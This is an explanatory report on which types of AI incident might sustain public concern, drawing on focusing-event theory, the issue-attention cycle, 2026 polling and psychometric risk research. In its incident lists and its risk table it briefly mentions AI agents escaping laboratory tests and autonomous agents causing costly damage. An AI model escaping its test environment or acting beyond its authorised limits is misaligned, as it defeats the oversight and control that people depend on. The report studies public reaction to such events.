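# Which AI Incidents Would Keep the Public Concerned? Candidate Types Compared and Ranked

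## What does it mean for public concern about AI to last?

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that people report about the technology and its effects, from lost jobs and fraud to the loss of human control over AI systems. Concern about older technologies has often jumped after an accident, a crime or a scandal and then sunk back, at very different speeds. The AI incidents that might produce such a jump include:

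- escapes of AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser) from laboratory tests
- harm to children who talk to chatbots
- fraud with cloned voices and faked video
- costly damage by agents acting on their own
- the theft of an AI model
- a cyberattack on infrastructure
- a market crash driven by AI trading
- a biological attack prepared with AI's help

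How long people would stay concerned after each of these is a different matter from how shocked they would be on the day.

### Focusing events and the issue-attention cycle

In political science, a *focusing event* is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that draws public and official attention to a problem. John Kingdon popularized the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that problems, policy proposals and politics (elections, the public mood) develop largely independently, and that major change becomes possible during short periods when all three line up, which he called policy windows. A disaster can open a policy window, but Kingdon thought it usually does so only when it confirms a worry people already had or is one of several similar events.

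Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), narrowed the definition of a focusing event. He requires the event to be sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or points to greater harm ahead, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public learns of it at almost the same time as policymakers, so nobody has a head start in shaping the story. Several AI incidents fit this definition poorly. A company that finds a fault, investigates for a month and then publishes its own account has had a month to shape the story. Voice-clone fraud is not sudden, because it reaches the public as many small private losses on different days.

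What comes after the burst of attention is the subject of the *issue-attention cycle*, which the economist Anthony Downs set out in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). It has five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** The harm already exists and some specialists are alarmed, but most people pay no attention.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A dramatic event wakes the public, which also believes for a while that society can fix the problem quickly.
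3. **Realizing the cost.** People learn that a remedy would take a lot of money or would demand sacrifices from large groups, sometimes including themselves.
4. **Gradual decline of interest.** Some lose heart, some feel threatened by the remedy and some get bored, while another issue enters its own second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** Attention stays low and returns in spasms. The agencies, laws and programs that the alarm produced carry on, and the issue gets more attention on average than it did before discovery.

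Downs argued that problems are likely to go this way if they hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit the majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting to watch for long. AI meets the second condition because so many people use it. In Rutgers' summer 2026 survey, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool. Whether AI meets the other two depends on the incident. Downs expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than concern about most problems, because pollution was visible, threatened nearly everyone, and could be blamed on a small group.

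The cycle has no timetable. Stage four might take a month or ten years, and telling those cases apart takes measurement.

### Concern, salience and four ways to measure them

*Concern* is how worried people say they are about an issue when a pollster asks, and *salience* is how prominent the issue is in their minds without prompting. Someone can tell a pollster they are very concerned about AI but rarely think about it otherwise.

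Pollsters usually measure concern by **stated worry**. They name a topic and offer a scale from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all". This method picks up mild opinions, and pollsters can repeat the same question for years. Its weakness is that respondents can say they are worried without giving anything up. *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds* (Word & Brown, 2026) reports that a majority of Americans had at least some worry about all 16 national problems on Gallup's list.

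A stricter test of salience is the "most important problem" question, which asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country without offering a list (Gallup, 2026). Some people name more than one, so the answers of 1,001 adults in May 2026 added up to 133%, but issues still mostly compete for a single place. An issue can therefore lose salience simply because another problem got worse. The question is also imprecise for issues that few people name, since 1% of that sample is about ten people.

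**News volume**, a count of articles or broadcast minutes, measures how much coverage editors supply. A trial or an anniversary can revive coverage even when the audience feels much as it did before. **Search interest**, usually taken from Google Trends, is a quicker measure. The index sets the busiest moment in the chosen period at 100 and scales the rest to it, so it is a good measure of how fast curiosity fades but doesn't show how many people were curious. It also doesn't show why people searched, and they may have been afraid or just doing homework.

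None of these measures can substitute for the others. If searches collapse within two weeks but stated worry holds for two years, concern has lasted even though curiosity has faded.

### How much of a rise remains

To compare events of different sizes, it helps to ask what fraction of the increase was still there later. The *share of the rise retained* is

(later level − level before the event) ÷ (peak level − level before the event).

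In a hypothetical case, 20% of people say they are very worried about AI before an incident, 50% say so at the peak, and 29% say so a year later. Concern rose 30 points and 9 of those points remain, so 30% of the rise (9 ÷ 30) was retained.

The figure is easy to misuse. An event that lifts worry from 20% to 24% and keeps it there retains 100% of its rise, but that is only 4 points, compared with 9 for the invented incident. A 4-point rise is also about as large as the margin of error in an ordinary national poll, so the share computed from it is close to noise. All three readings have to come from the same survey question, and something other than the event may have changed the level of worry between them.

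The formula can be applied to a real decline in Americans' concern about terrorism. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) compiles 25 years of Gallup readings. In October 2001, the month after the September 11 attacks, 46% of Americans named terrorism as the top problem, and in August 2026 fewer than 1% did. Even if the level before the attacks was zero, the share retained is at most 1 ÷ 46, or about 2%.

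That is a nearly total loss on a measure of salience, after an attack that killed almost 3,000 people on live television. Concern fell less on other measures. Terrorism is now among the problems that Americans worry about least, according to Word & Brown, but it is also one of the 16 about which most people still report some worry. The Department of Homeland Security and the airport checks that followed the attacks also remain, which fits Downs's last stage. Part of the fall reflects competition from other issues. GZERO Media describes the economy and the government itself replacing terrorism as concerns, which could happen without anyone feeling safer.

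In the same data, the share naming government and politicians as the top problem rose by 9 points to 29% after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and it was 32% in January 2026. The formula gives 133% retained, which would mean that the riot's effect on concern had grown over five years. However, GZERO Media links the 2026 level to the deployment of immigration agents in states such as Minnesota. A retained share is evidence of an event's lasting effect only if no later event of the same kind has raised concern again. This will be a constant difficulty with AI, where incidents now come close together.

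### The starting point in 2026

Concern about AI in the United States was already widespread before any mass-casualty incident. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 38% of adults very concerned and another 42% somewhat concerned. The combined figure varied little by generation, at 78% among the youngest adults and 82% among baby boomers. The poll also found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% eleven months earlier, and that 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

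In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 39% said AI does more harm than good, a much lower figure than Quinnipiac University's for what looks like the same opinion. Most of the gap probably comes from the wording. Gallup asked about society in general and offered a middle answer, equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose, while Quinnipiac asked about daily life and reports only the two opposed answers. Gallup's trend is more informative, with the share seeing more harm at 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Concern therefore fell and rose again during a period when no single AI disaster dominated the news.

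More Americans also say they are angry about AI. Rutgers found that half were worried about it, and that the share who said they were angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026. The sample was large (5,154 people) but came from an online panel rather than random selection, so the change between waves is more reliable than the exact percentages. The waves were nearly two years apart, so the change can't be attributed to any single event, including the escapes of AI agents from tests that summer.

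Public concern about AI differs widely between countries. *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, found that about half of adults in Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, much as in the United States. The share in South Korea was 16%, so an incident that confirms a common fear in Italy might surprise people there.

AI had low salience, however, in the campaign for the US midterm elections of November 2026, ranking low in most polls of voters' priorities. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), it was 11th of 16 issues, just behind gun policy. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) summarizes a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in which AI ranked far behind the economy, health care and the war with Iran.

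Gallup's October list is a harder case. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported the economy, healthcare and the Iran war at the top. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reported that climate change came last of the 11 issues, with 29% calling it extremely important. Neither UA.News nor EconoTimes gives a figure for AI as a separate issue. The only AI-related item in their accounts is the construction of data centers, which house the computers AI runs on. EconoTimes puts that item at 30%, one point above climate change.

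| Poll in 2026 | What people were rating | AI or nearest item | Top answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, October (Pew Research Center) | Very important to their vote | 44% | Economy, 84% |
| AP-NORC, October (EconoTimes) | Among the most important issues in their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Gallup, October (EconoTimes, UA.News) | Extremely important to their vote | 30% (data-center construction) | Economy and healthcare, 50% each |
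| Gallup, May (Gallup) | Most important problem, no list offered | Under 1% ("advancement of computers/technology") | Government and poor leadership, 26% |

More than two in five voters include AI when they are given a list of issues and can call all of them important, but almost nobody mentions it when asked to name a problem themselves. Gallup has no separate category for AI, and its nearest one never rose above 1% between November 2025 and May 2026, a level similar to terrorism's. NDTV's *US Midterms* offers some evidence to the contrary, citing a September Emerson College poll that put AI regulation among the most important factors in people's votes. But respondents to that poll were also rating issues that had been named for them.

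Stated worry can't rise much after an incident, because 80% of Americans already call themselves concerned. A shift from "somewhat" to "very" concerned would therefore be better evidence of an effect than a change in the total. Salience can rise much further, because under 1% of Americans name AI on the open question. An incident that raised that share to 10%, and left it at 5% a year later, would have changed American opinion more than anything in the polls so far.

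### The dispute over warning shots

Many people who work on the risks of AI expect a *warning shot*, an incident short of catastrophe that makes people take a larger danger seriously. (AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) quotes another definition, which reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of a worse one.) They reason that extreme dangers from AI sound like science fiction until something happens, and that visible harm would persuade people after years of argument have failed to.

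AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, collected cases from other technologies that give this view some support. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did harm too small to measure, but no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades. After Chernobyl in 1986, European opinion turned sharply against nuclear power, Italy closed its plants following a referendum, and governments agreed to two treaties on nuclear emergencies.

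In other cases in the collection, the amount of harm poorly predicts the reaction. Safety rules were already tightening before the Three Mile Island accident, and utilities had already canceled many reactors. COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory, though this is unproven. AI Impacts found some efforts to ban the riskiest virus research afterwards, but no significant change of policy. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering, yet AI Impacts lists it among the causes of growing opposition to genetically modified food, which rose by double digits in many European countries in the late 1990s. These cases are also a biased sample, because an accident that everyone forgot is unlikely to be on such a list.

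Critics of the warning-shot idea argue that an AI disaster would normally cause confusion. One of their examples is an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and causes several thousand deaths. News of the deaths would come out one hospital at a time. The first reports might mention a power failure, the next a bad software update, and a bereaved family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and the next such story would be less shocking. In the critics' view, an event works as a warning only for people who already have a picture of the world in which it means something, can recognize it quickly, and can see what to do next.

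Defenders of a milder version point to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It injured nobody, but within a year it had led to open letters from researchers, new government institutes for AI safety and an international summit in Britain that produced a non-binding declaration. Critics reply that ChatGPT had this effect because almost everyone already believed that computers could not talk like that, and immediately saw that they were wrong.

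So the disagreement is largely about how well the public can interpret an event by itself. The 2026 polls give mixed evidence. Most Americans now expect harm from AI, so they already have a way to interpret a bad event. But their understanding of the technology is weaker. When Rutgers asked people to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, they averaged 48% correct, and daily users did hardly better at 49%. People may therefore be quick to blame AI but blame it for the wrong thing. They may also stay worried without any law changing, since Kingdon's other conditions, a workable proposal and willing politicians, do not depend on how frightened people are.

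### Four criteria, and what a ranking can claim

We compare the candidates on four properties of an incident. *Scale* is the number of people harmed and the money lost. *Visibility* is whether people who were not there can see or be shown the harm, and understand it. *Attributability* is how readily most people would accept that the harm would not have happened without AI. The hospital example lacks attributability for weeks. *Victim profile* is whether the public can name the victims, considers them blameless and sees them as similar to itself.

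A ranking on these criteria compares how long concern would last if an incident of each type happened. It does not account for how probable the incident is, so a biological attack could rank above voice-clone fraud even if the fraud is a daily occurrence and the attack never happens.

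## How do dread and unfamiliarity shape the fear of different AI incidents?

People's fear of a technology is only loosely related to the harm it does. When a group of Americans rated 30 hazards in 2013, they put nuclear power above motor vehicles, although car crashes kill and injure far more people every year. Since the 1970s, psychologists have explained such gaps with the *psychometric model* of risk perception, which describes a hazard by how people see it, such as whether they think they could avoid it or whether they think it might kill many people at once. Those questions also apply to AI incidents, including ones that have not happened yet.

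### Thirty hazards on nine scales

The model began with *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), a study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues. They gave 76 people in Oregon a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants came from the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and included members' husbands. Some judged how much each item benefited society, and others judged its risk of death. Everyone then decided whether each item's current risk was acceptable and, if it wasn't, how many times safer the item would have to be.

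Finally, the participants scored every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- whether people take the risk on voluntarily
- whether death or injury comes at once or later
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
- how precisely science knows it
- how far a person can avoid death or serious injury by skill or diligence
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once
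- whether people have learned to live with it and can think about it calmly, or dread it at a gut level
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online in August 2013 with 75 Americans. Five of their 30 hazards show that the scales can combine in very different ways. The last column shows how risky participants rated each hazard. They gave the least risky item on the list a 10 and rated the others relative to it, so a 64 means more than six times as risky as that item.

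| Hazard | Kills many at once | Dreaded | Fatal | Controllable | Old | Unknown to those exposed | Perceived risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 64 |
| Smoking | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 56 |
| Motor vehicles | 4.1 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 50 |
| Commercial aviation | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 34 |
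| Food coloring | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 17 |

Nuclear power and commercial aviation scored the same for killing many people at once, but participants thought nuclear power was almost twice as risky. Smoking inspires little dread and kills people one at a time, but participants rated it nearly as risky as nuclear power because everybody knows that it kills. Any AI harm that builds up slowly and becomes common knowledge could seem risky for the same reason.

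### How nine scales become two

The nine scales overlap, much as a man's height, shoe size and arm length are related because all three depend on how big he is. In the 2013 data, the hazards people dreaded were usually also the ones they considered fatal (a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation) and the ones that could kill many at once (0.68).

*Factor analysis* is a statistical method for finding such overlaps. It uses the correlations between all pairs of scales to build a combined score, called a factor, that captures as much of the variation among the hazards as possible. It then builds a second factor from the variation the first left unexplained, and continues until another factor would add little.

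A scale's *loading* is its correlation with a factor. In 2013 the dread scale had a loading of 0.90 on one of the two main factors and −0.20 on the other. Squaring these loadings shows that the two factors accounted for 81% and 4% of the differences in dread, or 85% together. Across all nine scales, they accounted for 84% of the differences, and a third factor would have added only 6%. Two numbers therefore describe a hazard nearly as well as nine, so researchers can plot every hazard as a point on a map.

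The map plots perceived risk on two axes. *Dread* combines fear, lack of control, fatal consequences and catastrophic potential, while *unknown risk* combines newness, invisibility, delayed effects and poor understanding. Nuclear power was very high on both axes in 1978, while bicycles are low on both.

The calculation finds the groups, but researchers have to name them. The 1978 team called its factors "technological risk" and "severity", and its dread scale loaded about equally on both (0.67 and 0.60). In later work, lack of control also loaded on the dread factor. Most maps leave out a third factor, the number of people exposed, although studies of this kind have repeatedly found it, as Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018) report in their review, *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*

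### Signal value and social amplification

In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic used the map to explain why some small accidents have large consequences. A train wreck can kill many people and hardly change how the public thinks about trains, while a minor accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can do lasting damage to a whole industry because people treat it as a warning. He called this an accident's signal potential. *Signal value* here means how far people take one event as a sign that more and worse events will follow.

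Slovic argued that a hazard's place on the map largely determines the signal value of its accidents. People already know that trains sometimes crash, so they learn little from another crash. They have almost no experience of reactor accidents, so if experts have said that one is nearly impossible, a single accident suggests that the experts were wrong. The accident at Three Mile Island had high signal value because the risk was both unknown, which made the accident informative, and dreaded, which made the information frightening.

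Most people learn of an event from someone else, so the signal it sends depends on how others report it. Roger Kasperson and colleagues, Slovic among them, described this process in 1988 as the *social amplification of risk*. Scientists, journalists, interest groups and friends first select, interpret and pass on information about the event. People and institutions then react, for example by avoiding a product or demanding a law, and their reactions have further effects. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) uses radiation at low doses as its main example. Technical experts consider such doses a minor danger, but public concern about them has had substantial effects on society and the economy. The same process can also weaken a signal. This matters more for AI than for aviation, because a plane crash produces wreckage that anyone can photograph, while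 an AI agent that leaves its test environment produces computer logs that the public depends on a company or an investigator to explain.

### Where the AI incidents belong on the map

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) reports the largest set of ratings on these scales, the Basel Risk Norms. The norms cover 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. The researchers used human votes and language software to select, from 10,351 nouns and verbs, those that people could regard as a risk. One group of 1,506 people each rated the riskiness of 100 items, from −100 (safe) to +100 (risky). Another 2,360 people each rated 20 items on the nine scales.

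The ratings are a weak guide to AI in 2026. The researchers finished collecting them on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT's release, when few people had talked to a capable AI system. The entries are also single words or two-word phrases, so one rating of "artificial intelligence" covers both a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm and a trading system that sets off a crash.

The placements in the following table are therefore inferred from the wording of the nine scales, not from survey results. They assume an incident of each type that is serious enough to lead the national news.

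| Incident type | Dread | Unknown risk | Likely signal value | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Very high | High | Very high | Many could die of something they cannot see or avoid |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Nobody chooses to be exposed, but outages are familiar and usually not fatal |
| Chatbot harm to children | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high | Deaths come singly, from a new product whose conversations parents rarely see |
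| Damage by an autonomous agent | Low (money) to high (deaths) | High | Medium to high | The cause is new, and the dread depends on what the agent damages |
| Escape of agents from a laboratory test | Medium | Very high | High, if people understand it | Loss of control, but no visible victims |
| Market crash driven by AI trading | Medium | Medium | Medium | Crashes are an old danger, though AI's part in one would be obscure |
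| Theft of an AI model | Low | High | Low at first | The harm is delayed and hard to picture |
| Voice-clone and deepfake fraud | Low | Low to medium | Low | An old crime by a new method, with one victim at a time |

Only the biological attack is high on both dread and unfamiliarity, and its placement is the most certain in the table, because a deliberate epidemic is close to the extreme on nearly every scale, whatever part AI had in it. An escape of AI agents from a test is more like Three Mile Island, which did little direct harm but strongly suggested that worse could follow. But most people in 1979 had some idea of what a nuclear disaster would look like, and fewer people now have a similar idea of what an escaped AI agent might do.

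Model theft is also close to food coloring on the map. People in the 2013 study said they understood food coloring less than any other hazard, and they expected its effects to be delayed, but its perceived risk was only 17 because hardly anyone dreaded it. A stolen model is similarly mysterious, and the theft is unlikely to frighten people unless someone explains convincingly what the thieves could do with the model.

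The entry for harm to children is the least certain because none of the scales measure who gets hurt. A hazard that kills children one at a time could score the same as one that kills adults one at a time. The scales also treat choice as a property of the risk, while parents may feel that a child who downloads a chatbot hasn't made a real choice. Both limitations probably make harm to children look less alarming than it is. Experiments that compare messages about different AI harms are a better guide.

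The scales are also biased toward deaths. Participants in the original design judged the risk of dying and, on the severity scale, whether a mishap would be fatal. Four of the eight types (escapes, fraud, theft and a market crash) would normally kill nobody, so they start with low dread almost by definition. The scales may therefore understate how much people dread other harms, such as losing their savings.

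### What Americans say they fear

Dread and unfamiliarity alone don't determine which AI dangers worry the most people. If they did, extinction would rank first, because it would be fatal to everyone, beyond anyone's control, and entirely new. But in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 65% for job losses and 73% for AI hacking into secure systems.

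The polling question is partly about likelihood, which explains most of the contradiction. People can dread extinction and also consider it improbable. The psychometric model describes how people feel about a hazard but has no scale for whether the hazard is real. It was built with handguns, surgery and X-rays, whose dangers few people doubt.

The 2013 data hint at the same pattern. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used the two factors to predict perceived risk, each additional unit of dread was associated with a risk rating 4.4 points higher, while each additional unit of unknown risk was associated with a rating 4.5 points lower. The hazards that people considered riskiest were both dreaded and well understood. This suggests that unfamiliarity doesn't simply add to fear, and that people may need to feel some dread, or at least have an accepted explanation, before they see something mysterious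 as a danger. The finding is uncertain, however, because estimates based on only 30 hazards and nine overlapping scales are unstable. When the same researchers entered the nine scales separately, newer hazards came out as riskier.

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich compared the two kinds of AI risk experimentally, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, and others read about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation, or about AI's benefits. Participants were generally more worried about the immediate harms than about the catastrophic risks. Reading about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about the immediate harms.

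People can therefore become more worried about one AI danger without becoming less worried about another, at least when researchers measure concern by asking people how worried they are. The experiment also suggests that worry about far-fetched dangers has more room to grow. Hacking already alarms almost three-quarters of Americans, so another hack would add few people. An incident that made extinction seem possible could add many more to the 33% who worry about it, but only if they saw the connection. Headlines are a mild treatment, and their effect in a survey doesn't show how long people stay worried.

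People also consider benefits when they judge AI. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Philipp Brauner and colleagues showed 1,100 people in Germany 71 statements about what AI might do in future, from driving cars to taking part in warfare. Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each development was, and how good or bad it was overall. Perceived risks and benefits together explained about 96% of the differences in overall ratings between the statements, and benefits had the greater weight. How likely people thought a development was made no significant difference to its overall rating.

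This makes incidents involving useful products less likely to become lasting grievances. After a chatbot scandal, millions of people would still have a chatbot that helps them with their work. People get no benefit from a cloned voice that imitates their grandson, so they have little to weigh against the harm. The table suggests the opposite, because chatbot harm evokes more dread than fraud. The German data can't settle which effect is stronger because participants rated future developments, not actual incidents.

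Fear does not always lead people to demand action, either. In the 1978 study, people wanted the largest risk reductions for the hazards they thought riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. By 2013 the correlations had fallen to only 0.19 and 0.25. Handguns had the highest perceived risk (77), yet participants on average considered that level about acceptable. People can evidently see something as dangerous for decades without expecting it to become safer. If attitudes to AI followed the same pattern, people would still report high concern in polls while the pressure on governments faded.

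### Averages, unstable factors and the missing measure of time

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, the model's most persistent critic, argued in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) and other papers that its apparent success is largely a product of averaging. Researchers usually average all participants' ratings for each hazard and then show that average dread predicts average perceived risk. When Sjöberg tried to predict individual people's risk ratings, the model explained only around a fifth of the differences.

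Averaging people's ratings can greatly increase the share of the differences that a shared pattern explains. For example, ratings of a set of hazards might vary because of a pattern that everybody shares, with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and personal opinion, with a variance of 4. The shared pattern then explains 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, of the differences in single ratings. If a researcher averages the ratings of 100 people whose personal opinions are independent, the personal variance shrinks to 4 ÷ 100, or 0.04. The shared pattern now explains 1 ÷ 1.04, or 96%, of the differences in the averages, although nobody's opinion has changed.

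The same caution applies to the 96% in the German study of AI, because it describes differences between statements after averaging over people. It also applies to the Basel figures, where Hussain and colleagues found that the nine scales explained 81.8% of the differences in average perceived risk. They acknowledge that their averages combine men with women and younger with older people.

Defenders reply that averages are the right thing to study when the question is about hazards. To explain why nuclear power alarms a society more than cars do, we need the pattern that people share, and personal differences are a separate subject. Defenders can also cite the 2013 replication, whose participants came from a much more varied group than the League of Women Voters but still ranked the risks of the 30 hazards in nearly the same order 35 years later, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The Basel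 result is also a strong test, because it comes from hazards that were not used to fit the model.

That reply is good enough for comparing incident types, since that also means comparing hazards. It is weaker for judging how long public concern will last. Campaigns usually depend on a minority who stay angry after everyone else has lost interest, and two incidents with the same average dread could leave very different numbers of these people.

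A second criticism is that people's perceptions of risk don't always fit two factors. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Three scales (catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences) always belonged to the dread factor, and the two knowledge scales always belonged to unknown risk. But for two of the four subjects, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

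The Basel data, which cover 1,004 hazards, are messier still. Two factors again accounted for almost 80% of the differences in the nine scales, but the first accounted for most of that, and the second explained little more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first factor resembled dread and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. Newness and lack of knowledge were related to the first factor at least as strongly as to the second, so unknown risk was not a clean second factor and looks much less like a natural axis than it did with 30 hazards.

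For the AI incidents, the dread column of the table is therefore more trustworthy than the unknown column. Control and choice may also deserve separate attention, because the two-factor map includes them in dread. A person who falls for a cloned voice had some chance to hang up, while a person whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack had no chance to prevent it.

The nine scales also miss some influences. When Hussain and colleagues added information about which words people spontaneously associate with each risk, the share explained rose from 81.8% to 91.0%. The scales had missed some emotional influences and the effect of how often people encounter a word. Familiarity from repetition may therefore affect fear separately from whether people understand a hazard, which is relevant to AI because it is in the news every day.

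The model has no term for time, which is its most serious gap for the question of lasting concern. Participants rate each hazard once, so their ratings describe how they feel at the time of the survey. Even ratings that look permanent may partly reflect recent news. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey, general aviation scored 2.0 points higher than in 1978 on the scale for killing many people at once, and handguns scored 1.9 points higher. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that an airliner crash in San Francisco and a mass shooting in Florida, both in the month before their survey, may have contributed.

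Researchers can partly get around the problem by applying the model to dated texts. *Semantic Accounts of Risk Perception*, a set of slides on the Basel project by Hussain, Mata and Wulff, estimates the riskiness of the language in British parliamentary speeches from 1805 to 2004 and marks the two world wars along the curve. That measures what politicians talked about, but only repeated surveys can show whether ordinary people were still worried.

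The two surveys, taken 35 years apart, suggest that people can get used to a technology and still fear it. In 1978 nuclear power was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it had fallen to tenth of 30 on unknown risk, but it still scored highest on dread. If AI follows the same course, alarm that comes mainly from novelty, as with an escape from a laboratory test, should fade faster than alarm at the prospect of mass death. The evidence for a general rule is thin, because it comes from one technology rated by two different groups of people.

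High dread doesn't guarantee lasting salience either. The September 11 attacks evoked extreme dread, yet hardly any Americans now name terrorism as the country's top problem. Dread helps to explain why terrorism's salience peaked in October 2001, but the decline depended on later events, including whether similar attacks followed.

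## Which features of an event keep people concerned?

Researchers know far more about what gets an event into the news than about what keeps people worried a year later. News archives go back decades and anyone can search them, while pollsters rarely ask the right question just before a disaster. Most of the evidence for the four criteria is therefore about news coverage, official responses or charitable donations in the first days and weeks. This evidence supports some criteria better than others. It also suggests that concern about an event lasts longer when somebody organizes around it, which none of the four criteria measures.

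### Deaths count, but the kind of disaster counts more

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg checked whether the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN had covered 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The disasters killed an average of 590 people each. A disaster counted as covered if a story naming the country and the type of disaster aired between two days before it and 40 days after. The networks covered only about 10% of the disasters.

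Disasters that killed more people were more likely to make the news, but Eisensee and Strömberg found enormous differences between types. For every person killed by a volcano, 40,000 people would have to die in a drought for the networks to be equally likely to cover it. The ratio comes from a statistical model that holds other influences constant, and few real droughts kill anywhere near the four million people needed to match an eruption that killed 100, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size. The most likely reason for the difference is visibility. A volcano erupts on a particular day in front of cameras, while a drought kills over months, often through hunger or illness that would have killed some people anyway. Victims of epidemics are also at a disadvantage, according to a passage from the research quoted in the blog post *Natural disasters and news media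 bias* (2017).

More recent data from outside the United States show a similar bias. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage of a disaster was strongly related to the number of deaths, but earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received much more foreign coverage than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

Voice-clone fraud is more like a drought than a volcano, because it causes many small losses on different days. But both studies measure scale mainly in deaths, and neither estimates how many dollars of losses attract as much coverage as one death. That leaves little evidence on how scale affects coverage of fraud or a market crash, where most of the harm is financial.

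Coverage also depends on luck. A storm in India in 1998 killed 250 people, and a similar one in May 1999 killed 278. American networks covered the first storm, the US ambassador declared it a disaster two days later, and its victims received American aid. On the day of the second storm, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. The networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, whose victims got no US government aid.

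Eisensee and Strömberg found the same pattern in the full sample. US officials were less likely to declare a foreign disaster during the Olympic Games, when sport filled the news. The timing of the Olympics is unrelated to how badly a country needs help, so the news coverage must have affected the decisions. Similarly, an AI incident that could dominate the news in a quiet week in June might draw little lasting attention if companies disclose it in the week of an election.

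### How quickly coverage fades

Lugos and Gruppi (2026) studied the speed of the decline in *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*. They collected 126,602 online articles from the areas around 12 American events, six of them natural disasters, such as the Maui wildfires, and six of them attacks, such as the Uvalde school shooting. They separated articles about the event from all others and tracked both groups from seven days before the event to 30 days after.

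Coverage of both kinds of event peaked on the fifth day. That day accounted for about 9% of articles about an attack and 8% of those about a disaster, compared with a baseline of 3%. Coverage was back to the baseline after ten days.

The baseline is roughly the 2.6% of articles that each day would have if editors spread them evenly over the 38-day window. After ten days, the burst of extra attention had ended, but news sites were still publishing articles about the event at about the average rate for the period. The study ends at day 30, and each of its two curves averages only six events. It shows that the first burst lasts about a week and a half even for some of the deadliest events in the country, but it doesn't show which events people still cared about a year later.

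The words in the articles are a better clue to what lasts. On the day of an attack, "shooting", "victims" and "police" stood out. By day 30, "legislation" and "suspect" had become prominent, while articles about disasters had turned to "federal aid". The later coverage followed courts and lawmakers, who keep producing news after the event is over. Terms such as "racism" and "hate crime" were also prominent after the attacks, but this partly reflects the choice of events, since at least three of the six attacks led to hate-crime charges. An AI incident with a defendant, a lawsuit or a bill named after a victim would give reporters regular reasons to return to it, unlike one that ends with a software fix.

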